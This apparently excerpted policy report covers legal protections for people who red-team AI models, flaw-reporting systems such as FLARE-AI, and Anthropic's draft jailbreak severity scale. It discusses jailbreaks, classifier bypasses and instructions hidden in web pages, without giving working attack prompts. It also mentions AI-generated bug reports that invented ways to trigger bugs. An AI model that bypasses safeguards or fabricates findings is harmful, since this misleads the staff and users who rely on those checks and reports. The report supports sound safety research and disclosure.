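The Supreme Court rejected much of that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, although his department let him use the database only for police work. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to obtain that information, whatever his reasons. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as other people's files.

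By the same reasoning, someone who types a forbidden prompt into an ordinary ChatGPT account is misusing a system they are allowed to use, which probably isn't a federal computer crime. The law is less clear about someone who opens a new account after a ban, or who gets a model to reveal another user's data. The court also left open whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can. The ruling doesn't affect contracts, so a company can still close accounts or sue over a breach of its terms.

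In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. It doesn't stop companies from suing. It may also not cover a tester who looks for biased answers or bad medical advice, since neither is obviously a security flaw. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

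AI companies have already accused people who probe their models of hacking. Longpre and colleagues point out that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

The other federal law that worries testers is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), from 1998. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A company could argue that its model is such a work and that a tester who got past its filters or account blocks broke this law. Wilful violations for financial gain can be crimes.

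Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security researchers already have one. In the round that began in 2023, petitioners asked for another to cover research on the bias and "trustworthiness" of AI systems. They had to show that section 1201 itself was more likely than not to harm lawful uses of copyrighted works over the next three years. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) sets out this test.

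The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption in October 2024. She accepted that AI's trustworthiness matters, but found that the harms petitioners described "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to address the problem. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises her office on these requests, had supported an exemption. The Librarian followed Perlmutter's advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson, an official at the office, said the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research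 Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

Perlmutter's reasoning fits the most common problem, account bans. A company that bans a researcher is using its control over its own servers, and an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't reopen the account. But the refusal leaves testers without an exemption written for AI research if a company ever sues them for circumvention. For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office set a deadline of 24 August 2026 for petitions and issued its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. Exemptions from this round would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

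### How company rules affect research

Longpre and colleagues test AI systems themselves, and much of their evidence comes from informal discussions with each other and with other colleagues. They knew of people who, while doing public-interest research, had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous.

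In one reported case, an artist found that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost a user hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also added penalties for such research to its terms, including suspension and legal action.

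The rules also affect people who never lose an account. Some researchers waited for others to publish similar work and then copied their methods. Some used milder prompts instead of dangerous ones, or tested text when images would have been more revealing. Others told only close contacts about their most sensitive findings, because they didn't know what they could safely publish. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama models, which people can download and test without an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax.

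This evidence shows that bans happen, but not how often, and nobody can count the studies that researchers never started. The people in these discussions had all chosen to do safety research, so the sample leaves out anyone the terms scared off. But Longpre and colleagues cite about 20 published studies of attacks on released models. The terms probably had more effect on which failures and whose models people studied than on whether anyone did such research.

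The paper also compares the policies of seven companies as of early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process that the researchers could find. Inflection was therefore the only company where a banned tester could expect both a reason and an appeal.

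Several companies had safe harbors, but these covered traditional security problems, such as access to other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their safe harbors gave little protection to anyone whose findings would embarrass the company.

### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for companies. Under the first, a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claims under the DMCA, and waives any of its terms that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith.

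Promises like these are common in software security. GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, already treats research under its bounty as authorized under both laws. The proposal extends the same protection to tests for any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids. In return, researchers must test only the systems in scope, leave other people's data alone, promptly report what they find, and keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

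Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Protection would depend on a tester's actions rather than identity, and the tester would have to be able to justify those actions in court afterwards.

A company can keep its promise not to sue and still close the account. The second commitment, a technical safe harbor, deals with that. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts for good-faith research, and it restores any that it closes by mistake. Longpre and colleagues describe two ways to decide who qualifies:

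- **Before the research.** Universities, nonprofits or public bodies approve researchers, and the company gives each organization its own access keys. The organization answers for any misuse of its keys. Meta already shares social media data with academics in a similar way, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.
- **After a ban.** The researcher appeals, the company applies published criteria within a fixed time and gives its reasons, and ideally an independent body reviews the decision.

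In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). Eight months earlier, many prominent AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

### Whether a safe harbor shelters malicious users

One objection to these protections is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. A person who wants instructions for a weapon could collect them and, if caught, say it was a test.

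Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on how the tester behaves. Someone who gets dangerous answers and tells nobody has broken the duty to report, so the promise not to sue doesn't apply. It doesn't cover crimes either. This seems right for the legal safe harbor, because the promise doesn't give anyone an ability they lacked. A person planning an attack is also unlikely to worry about a lawsuit over terms of service, so the present rules mainly discourage people who care about following them.

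The reply is weaker for the technical safe harbor. If the company hesitates to close an account, its owner gets more attempts, and the model may have given the dangerous answer before anyone examines the owner's conduct. Approving testers in advance reduces that risk, but it favours people who belong to an institution. The Melbourne lawyer who did best in Gray Swan's original contests would have needed a university willing to take responsibility for a stranger's conduct. Longpre and colleagues also warn that companies might pick only a few partners and leave out their critics.

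Appeals are open to everyone, including malicious users, and give nobody extra access while they are pending. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts in a month and 100 of them belong to real researchers. If all 100 appeal, along with a tenth of the others, the company gets 1,090 appeals, and only about 9% are genuine. To identify those, staff would need evidence that is hard to invent afterwards, such as a report the researcher filed before the ban.

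Advance approval therefore seems better for tests that involve weapons, because a single answer can be dangerous. Appeals seem sufficient for tests of bias, privacy or bad advice, because a malicious user gains little from a few more attempts.

### Who has changed their terms

OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and then extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found its scope unclear. The word "academic", for instance, may exclude the many testers who don't work at a university.

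In February 2025, Stanford HAI reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, still follows software security practice. Under the policy, researchers should do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, and should notify the company before they publish. The first rule is hard to apply to a model, because a tester may need hundreds of prompts to demonstrate a rare failure.

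On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, adopters promise to exempt good-faith AI research from any of their terms that would interfere with it. They also promise not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even those who bypass technical protections, and to make their good faith known if someone else takes legal action against them. The definition of good faith resembles the Justice Department's but covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it includes harmful outputs unrelated to security. Testers may not qualify if they demand payment before handing over findings or copy a model to build a competing product.

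In its guidance, HackerOne also answers the complaint about sole discretion by telling companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to common best practice. The company can't withdraw the protection afterwards. HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute if they still disagree.

The text doesn't specifically cover account bans. A company that waives its terms for a researcher has less reason to close the researcher's account, but it doesn't promise to reopen a closed account or hear an appeal, which the technical safe harbor would require.

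A company also can't make promises for anyone else. If an airline adopts the safe harbor for a booking assistant that runs on OpenAI's model, it can authorize tests of the assistant, but OpenAI could still object to attacks on the underlying model. The safe harbor doesn't bind prosecutors either. The company's permission would make a charge of unauthorized access harder to prove, but it can't make other crimes legal.

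Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's safe harbor for AI testing, while its older safe harbor for software is on by default in new programmes. Companies that adopt the AI version get a badge on their programme page, where testers can check for it. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors and others as customers but does not identify any of them as adopters. CyberScoop names no adopters either, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to its questions.

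The European Union has obtained a stronger commitment for a smaller group of testers. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing the results. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

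The code covers both lawsuits and bans, and it limits how long a company can keep findings quiet. But it deals with the most serious risks, such as help with weapons, and protects evaluators the developer has accepted, so someone who finds a jailbreak at home can't clearly rely on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

A tester's protection depends heavily on what the tester does:

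| Conduct | Main risk | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Typing forbidden prompts into one's own account | A ban, or a claim for breach of contract | A safe harbor that covers safety research; *Van Buren* makes a federal computer-crime charge unlikely |
| Opening a new account after a ban | Another ban, and possibly a claim under computer-crime or copyright law | An appeal, where the company offers one |
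| Reaching other users' data | A computer-crime charge or lawsuit | Security safe harbors and the 2022 policy, if the tester stops at once and reports it |
| Attacking one company's product that runs on another's model | Action by the company that made no promise | Permission from both companies |
| Publishing a technique before the agreed date | Loss of safe harbor | None, unless the company agrees |
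| Creating or keeping sexual images of children | Prosecution, whatever the motive | None that a company can give |

### Material that is illegal to create or possess

Most of the risks in the table come from companies, which can waive them, but companies cannot waive the criminal law against sexual images of children. In Britain it is an offence to create or possess such images regardless of intent, even if they are made entirely by AI, according to the law firm CMS (2025). Longpre and colleagues warn that in some countries asking a model for such images can itself be illegal, even as part of a test. The legal safe harbor they propose would protect researchers only from civil claims, so they urge governments to protect this kind of testing by law.

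A tester should therefore never ask a model for such images, even to prove that its safeguards fail, and should not try to reproduce another person's report of them. Even a tester who creates a criminal image by accident could commit an offence, according to *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. The tester should not save the output, take a screenshot or send the file to the developer. It is safer to stop and describe what happened to the police or a hotline such as the foundation's, without including the image.

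The law also restricted developers. They could not legally check whether their own models would produce such images, so most relied on indirect and imperfect methods, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. Meanwhile, the foundation's confirmed reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025.

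On 12 November 2025, the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced a plan to let approved organizations test AI models for this material. An earlier version of the bill covered only child abuse images. According to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), the new version added extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and written material such as advice on grooming.

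The plan became law on 29 April 2026 in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the testing provisions took effect on 29 June. Section 111 lets the government make regulations, which can provide a defence for people whom a minister has authorized to test, but the provisions do not make any testing legal by themselves. The minister can attach conditions to an authorization, suspend it or withdraw it, and the regulations can make it a crime to break the conditions. Both houses of Parliament must first approve the regulations. The government does not appear to have made any by early December 2026, so testers still have no defence under this Act.

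The same Act makes it a crime to possess an AI model adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Researchers would need a copy to learn what these models can do. The UK government says in its factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), that it can also use the testing defence to permit them to possess one.

The AI Security Institute is working with the Home Office on the conditions, which should stop images from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. It expects the government to authorize only a few organizations, such as AI developers and charities. A member of the public who comes across such an image while testing a chatbot would still have no protection.

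## Filing a report and getting it to everyone affected

Testers who are protected from lawsuits and bans still have to tell the right people what went wrong, in enough detail for them to act. A software bug report can consist mostly of the file that triggers the bug, such as a damaged image that crashes a photo viewer. But a model's failure depends on the model version, the product and the settings, and it may happen only some of the time.

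### What a usable report contains

Suppose a parent in Cardiff writes to the maker of Owlet, an imaginary homework app: "Your tutor just gives kids the answers. Please fix it." An employee opens the app, asks three questions, gets three helpful hints and closes the complaint. The parent was right but hadn't mentioned that the family uses the app in Welsh. A report that staff could act on would look more like this:

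| Part of the report | What the parent writes | Why staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Heron 3, according to the app's settings page on 14 September | Other versions may behave differently |
| Access route | Owlet's tablet app, on a free account in Wales | The same model may have other instructions or filters elsewhere |
| Settings | Pupil mode on, memory off, questions in Welsh | Staff can copy the conditions |
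| Policy violated | Owlet's published promise that pupil mode gives hints and never final answers | The behaviour breaks a rule and isn't just a matter of taste |
| Steps to reproduce | Open a new chat, type one of the 20 attached fraction problems, ask for the answer | Staff can repeat the test |
| Success rate | A full answer in 36 of 200 runs in Welsh and 1 of 200 in English | Staff know how many tries a fair check needs |
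| Likely harm | Pupils miss practice, but nobody is in danger | Urgent reports can go first |
| Who else is affected | Another app built on Heron 3 gave full answers in 9 of 50 runs in Welsh | The fault is probably in the model, so its developer should know too |
| Disclosure plans | A post on a parents' forum in 30 days; nobody else knows yet | Staff know how long they have |

Longpre and colleagues surveyed AI reporting forms for a project called FLARE-AI. Most forms ask only for the model's name, but developers told the researchers that they need the version, access route and location to fix a flaw. Developers also wanted a better way to identify the session, so that staff can find the conversation in the company's records. Being able to find it should help most with failures that nobody can repeat, because staff can check what the model wrote without reproducing it.

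People filing reports can't answer every useful question. Academics who advised the project doubted that an outsider could tell whether a failure came from the training data or from the product's hidden instructions. Forms therefore need an "unknown" option so that people don't guess.

Staff need to know the failure rate to decide how many times to test. In Welsh the rate is 18%, so three tries would all miss the failure 55% of the time, and even an employee who had tested in Welsh would probably have closed the parent's first complaint. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure, staff need ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) tries, where p is the failure rate. That is 16 tries in Welsh but about 600 in English.

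Reporters should count only the runs they make after discovering the problem. The parent started testing because the tutor had just given an answer away, so including that first answer would inflate the rate. The 200 new runs in Welsh give a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 24% for the true rate, while a single screenshot is compatible with almost any rate above zero.

A low failure rate can do more damage than a high one if it applies to many more questions. If pupils ask Owlet 50,000 questions a week in Welsh and two million in English, failure rates of 18% and 0.5% mean it gives away 9,000 answers in Welsh and 10,000 in English. But the English rate is based on one failure in 200 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%. The company should run more tests before deciding which problem is bigger.

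### A standard report and a centre to send it to

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 researchers in machine learning, law, security and policy, proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI models. Two of the 34, Longpre and Appel, explain that many researchers who find flaws tell nobody, and that others tell only one of the affected developers.

The paper proposes a standard flaw report with much the same contents as the parent's, plus timestamps and tags that help staff prioritize. It also includes a checklist for testers. Companies would publish rules of engagement that tell testers what they may do, and would promise not to sue anyone who follows them.

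The paper also calls on companies to accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Companies would need a reporting system that lets people stay anonymous while answering questions from staff trying to reproduce the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which can't do this.

Their most ambitious proposal is an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to everyone who might need to act, including developers, app makers, sites that host models, suppliers of training data and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would decide how long to wait before telling the public and handle companies' requests for more time.

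A centre with these powers could help when companies disagree about a deadline. If eight companies share a flaw and one needs an extra month, someone has to decide whether the other seven companies' users should wait for a warning. But a centre that stores descriptions of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers.

### What FLARE-AI found and built

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is an open-source reporting form that puts much of the 2025 proposal into practice. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine people from AI developers, 14 academics and staff of bug bounty platforms, incident databases and coordination centres. They identified five problems and designed a response to each:

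| Problem | What they found | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels | A page that lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each |
| Scope is unclear, and categories clash | Some systems take only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and they classify harms differently | The form accepts every kind of flaw and sorts them afterwards |
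| Forms ask for different things | Many omit details that staff need | Six required fields, and up to 30 in all |
| Reports stay with whoever receives them | Little evidence that developers share reports with competitors | One report can go to many recipients |
| Few forms give guidance on illegal material | A reporter could break the law by attaching evidence | The form stops such reports and directs people to the authorities |

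Of the 12 systems, only Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's let people report anonymously. Nine had a way to make reports public, and eight had processes for coordinating with other organizations. Those eight include systems run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though there is little sign that these developers share reports with rivals.

The forms ranged from seven fields, on OpenAI's form for security bugs, to 53, on one run by MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI. Forms with more fields don't always collect more information. OpenAI's security form covered 11 of the types of information the researchers looked for, while its form for reporting harmful content had 12 to 15 fields and covered eight. Recipients said they needed to know whether a reporter had gone public or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for this on their forms.

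These counts cover 12 well-known systems that the researchers chose, not a random sample. Two belong to OpenAI, and one is a framework with no public form from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The researchers checked the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since.

FLARE-AI's form has eight steps. In the first, the reporter answers questions about past harm, possible misuse and sexual images of children. The answers on harm and misuse determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The Owlet report would probably be a hazard, so the parent wouldn't have to answer questions about attackers.

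In the second step, the reporter names the affected system and can add contact details. Later steps cover what happened, who could be hurt, how to reproduce the flaw and what the reporter plans to publish. When the reporter selects a product, the form links to that product's policies, which makes it easier to find the rule the model broke.

The consultations changed several details. An early version had a single scale for harm, but academics objected that a problem like flattery can be serious for society even if it looks minor for each user. The form now has separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society. The team also renamed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the old label seemed to require reporters to admit their own wrongdoing.

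In the last step, the form preselects developers, coordination centres and databases based on the earlier answers, and the reporter chooses which of them should get the report. The reporter can also download the report and send it privately. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which avoids some of the risk of doing so. Developers can also receive full technical details while incident databases get only what is safe to publish.

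The output is a structured file that other organizations' software can read and convert to their own formats, but it can still be incomplete. The paper's sample report is about a researcher who extracted part of OpenAI's models. Its system field lists only GPT‑3.5‑Turbo, but its description also names ada and babbage, so a program that searched only the system field would miss those two models.

Longpre and colleagues' evidence on FLARE-AI so far comes from feedback sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. The sessions helped the team fix confusing wording, but the form is also meant for ordinary users, and the people consulted were experts, mostly from North America and Europe. The team hasn't shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports, quicker sorting or faster repairs, and leaves those questions for future research.

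FLARE-AI was only partly working when it launched on 1 July 2026. The paper describes sending reports automatically to a choice of dozens of organizations, but *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) called the public version a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a file that the reporter had to download and send.

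### How one flaw reaches several companies

The finder can notify each company directly. No company then has to rely on a rival to hear about the flaw, and the finder controls what each one learns. But Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. The finder also has to work out which companies' models are affected.

Organizations that evaluate AI regularly can set disclosure rules in advance. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, requires them to publish a disclosure policy. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the evaluator Transluce warns developers about security vulnerabilities before it publishes. These include universal jailbreaks and the most serious weaknesses in safeguards against help with hacking or biological weapons. Most of the problems Transluce finds count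 as behavioural flaws instead, such as patterns that make a model unreliable or harm its users' wellbeing.

Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability also requires that a specific and feasible technical fix exist. That condition fits software better than jailbreaks. A developer without a quick fix needs the warning even more.

A finder can also leave the coordination to CERT/CC. Its platform, VINCE, accepts reports and is one of the destinations FLARE-AI connects to. Specialists at CERT/CC and a related AI security team review each report from FLARE-AI and coordinate disclosure if the report warrants action. CERT/CC coordinated disclosure in April 2025 for the two jailbreaks that affected several chatbots.

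Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who file reports might spot a problem in one model but don't check whether other companies' products share it. Her staff can check, but they are less obviously suited to a report like the one about Owlet, which involves no attacker or security weakness. CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's system, but Longpre and colleagues list only vulnerabilities as within its scope.

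Developers can also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. This could be fast, since the companies' staff already understand the technical details. This channel is less useful to outsiders, who may never learn whether the company they told passed the report on. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet, because a competitor could use a reported weakness in its marketing.

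### When reports arrive faster than staff can check them

A simpler reporting process also makes it easier to send bad reports. In 2026, AI-written submissions strained many bug bounty programs. Nearly all the evidence for this concerns bugs in ordinary software, and it doesn't show whether reports about harmful model outputs have caused the same problem.

A language model can write a convincing report in minutes, but a person may need much longer to discover that it's wrong. If 19 of every 20 reports are invalid and each report takes half an hour to check, staff spend ten hours checking reports for every real bug.

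Google first asked for better evidence in reports to the bounty program for its open-source software, which pays $100 to $31,337 per bug. In March 2026 the team complained that some AI-generated reports invented ways to trigger a bug or described bugs that hardly mattered. Google's statement asked for "higher-quality proof" regardless of who or what had written the report, although CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) described the new rule as a ban on AI-generated submissions.

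That wasn't enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". According to Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026), Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and will process reports it had already received. Reports closely linked to its AI products go to a separate bounty. Google plans to redesign the programme and give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

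GitHub kept its bounty open but announced in May 2026 that it would judge reports more strictly on whether they included a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. Researchers may use AI as long as they check its findings before reporting them. GitHub now sends merchandise instead of money for findings that lead to a small fix but pose no significant risk.

Two months later, GitHub (2026) split the programme into two tiers. The invitation-only tier pays $1,000 for a low-severity bug and at least $30,000 for a critical one, while the public tier pays $250 and $10,000. A researcher can qualify for the invitation-only tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers to the public tier can submit up to four reports while they build a record.

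Other programmes limited the number of reports or closed. Apple now caps how many reports each researcher can have open at once, and those who reach the undisclosed limit reportedly wait 30 days before filing again (Ticong, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, 2026). HackerOne paused submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool, had already left the programme in January because of the flood of reports (Privacy Guides, *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*, 2026). Some open-source maintainers have stopped accepting AI-generated security reports (Otto, *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*, 2026).

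Some of the AI-assisted reports are useful. Bitdefender, a security company, notes that Apple fixed around 100 flaws in two updates and credited AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as its own tools. Bitdefender also mentions a concern that strict filters will frustrate researchers who have found real flaws.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, thinks maintainers no longer owe a quick response and public credit to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They owed these when outsiders offered rare insight and kept it confidential. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), he argues that language models have made the insight common, and that confidentiality is worth less because attackers can run the same models. The rare skill now is telling which findings are real, and maintainers can't rely on a stranger for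 that.

Google's spending suggests that outside reports still have value. It paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. But for Chrome and Android, Google now asks for short reports with little more than a way to reproduce the bug, which fits Valsorda's point that checking reports is the bottleneck.

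His argument applies to some reports about AI models. A company can use its own models to search for jailbreaks, so an outsider's jailbreak may become less special as those searches improve. But a company can't learn from an automated search that someone followed its chatbot's medical advice and ended up in hospital. Only that person, or someone close to them, can report it.

For the same reason, companies should be careful about copying the limits that software programmes have adopted. Requiring people to build a track record is reasonable for professional bug hunters, but most people who receive a harmful answer will report only one failure in their lives. Requiring working proof would also exclude those who can't make the model repeat the answer. In these cases, companies can better check a report by looking up the conversation in their own records, provided they kept it and the user can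 identify it.

GitHub's rules already exclude some failures of AI models. If a user gives an AI tool untrusted material and it produces unexpected output, GitHub generally holds the user responsible for choosing to trust the material. That is reasonable for a programmer who knowingly runs unfamiliar code, but harsher on someone who asks an agent to summarize a web page and can't see the instructions hidden in it.

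FLARE-AI could increase the number of invalid reports that staff have to sort through. Anyone can submit a report anonymously by completing six fields, and once the routing works fully, each report could reach a dozen organizations. A hundred invalid reports would then become 1,200. Security researchers warned the project about near-identical reports that differ only in the wording of a prompt, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Grouping would save staff time without excluding anyone. For gradual harms like flattery, the size of a group would also be useful evidence, as long as real users had sent the reports.

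## Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Once staff have confirmed a report, they need to decide how urgent it is. A grade helps them choose what to repair first, what to pay the finder and whom to warn. It also lets people outside the company compare cases. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the danger of a jailbreak of the company's model Claude Fable 5, and they had no agreed scale for grading it.

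CVSS, the obvious candidate for grading jailbreaks, scores software bugs from 0 to 10, mostly by what they let an attacker do to computer systems. Suppose one jailbreak gets a chatbot to write a crude limerick and another gets it to write working ransomware. In both cases the user types into a public website and doesn't read, change or destroy anything on the developer's servers. On a strict reading both jailbreaks score 0, because the harm the ransomware does to other people's systems isn't counted.

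CVSS has a mixed record with software too. A score doesn't show whether attackers are using a bug or whether the affected machine is exposed to them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing which bugs to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a bug in the next 30 days and can help organizations address the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies.

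### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities at five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

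A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond tools they already have | No gain (0) | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A single vulnerability (0) | Many different targets or types of attack |
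| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential (0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

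Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that discoverability also has a middle level, for techniques that standard red-teaming would find.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain concerns hacking skill, and depends partly on whether the output would help an expert or only a beginner. Ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. If a jailbreak takes a language model specialist a week of prompting but produces attacks that would help even an expert hacker, it scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

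An attacker gains less from a jailbreak when the model's output is unreliable. If a jailbroken model lists 100 suspected flaws in a program and only two are real, identifying those two takes the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

A finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. This rule covers a common kind of false alarm. Anthropic designs its safety classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Someone who gets one of those harmless requests past the classifier has bypassed a safeguard but gained nothing useful for an attack.

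Otherwise, the total of the four scores sets a provisional level. Staff may raise that level if they think the total understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. There may be no way to fix the jailbreak soon. Or it may become much worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

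The second of these is a questionable measure of severity. If nobody can block a jailbreak soon, that is a good reason to warn people about it, but not to fix it first.

Mitchell gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already contain it.

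### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic's main worked example uses Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free logging component that a huge number of Java programs include. The flaw let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of somebody jailbreaking a model into finding Log4Shell at a time when no other tool or model could find it. The capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If somebody jailbreaks a model into finding the same flaw today, the gain is zero because every scanner detects it, so scoring stops and the grade is CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing. The flaw's own CVSS score is still 10, the maximum.

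Some invented scores show how each axis affects the total. Suppose the 2021 jailbreak scores 4 for gain, 0 for breadth because it works on only this flaw, 1 for ease because it takes skilled prompting, and 0 for discoverability because the finder keeps it secret. The total is 5. If the technique also worked on a second kind of flaw, breadth might rise to 1 and the total to 6. A simpler prompt could likewise add a point for ease. If the finder posted the technique online, discoverability would quickly rise to its maximum, even though the model hadn't changed.

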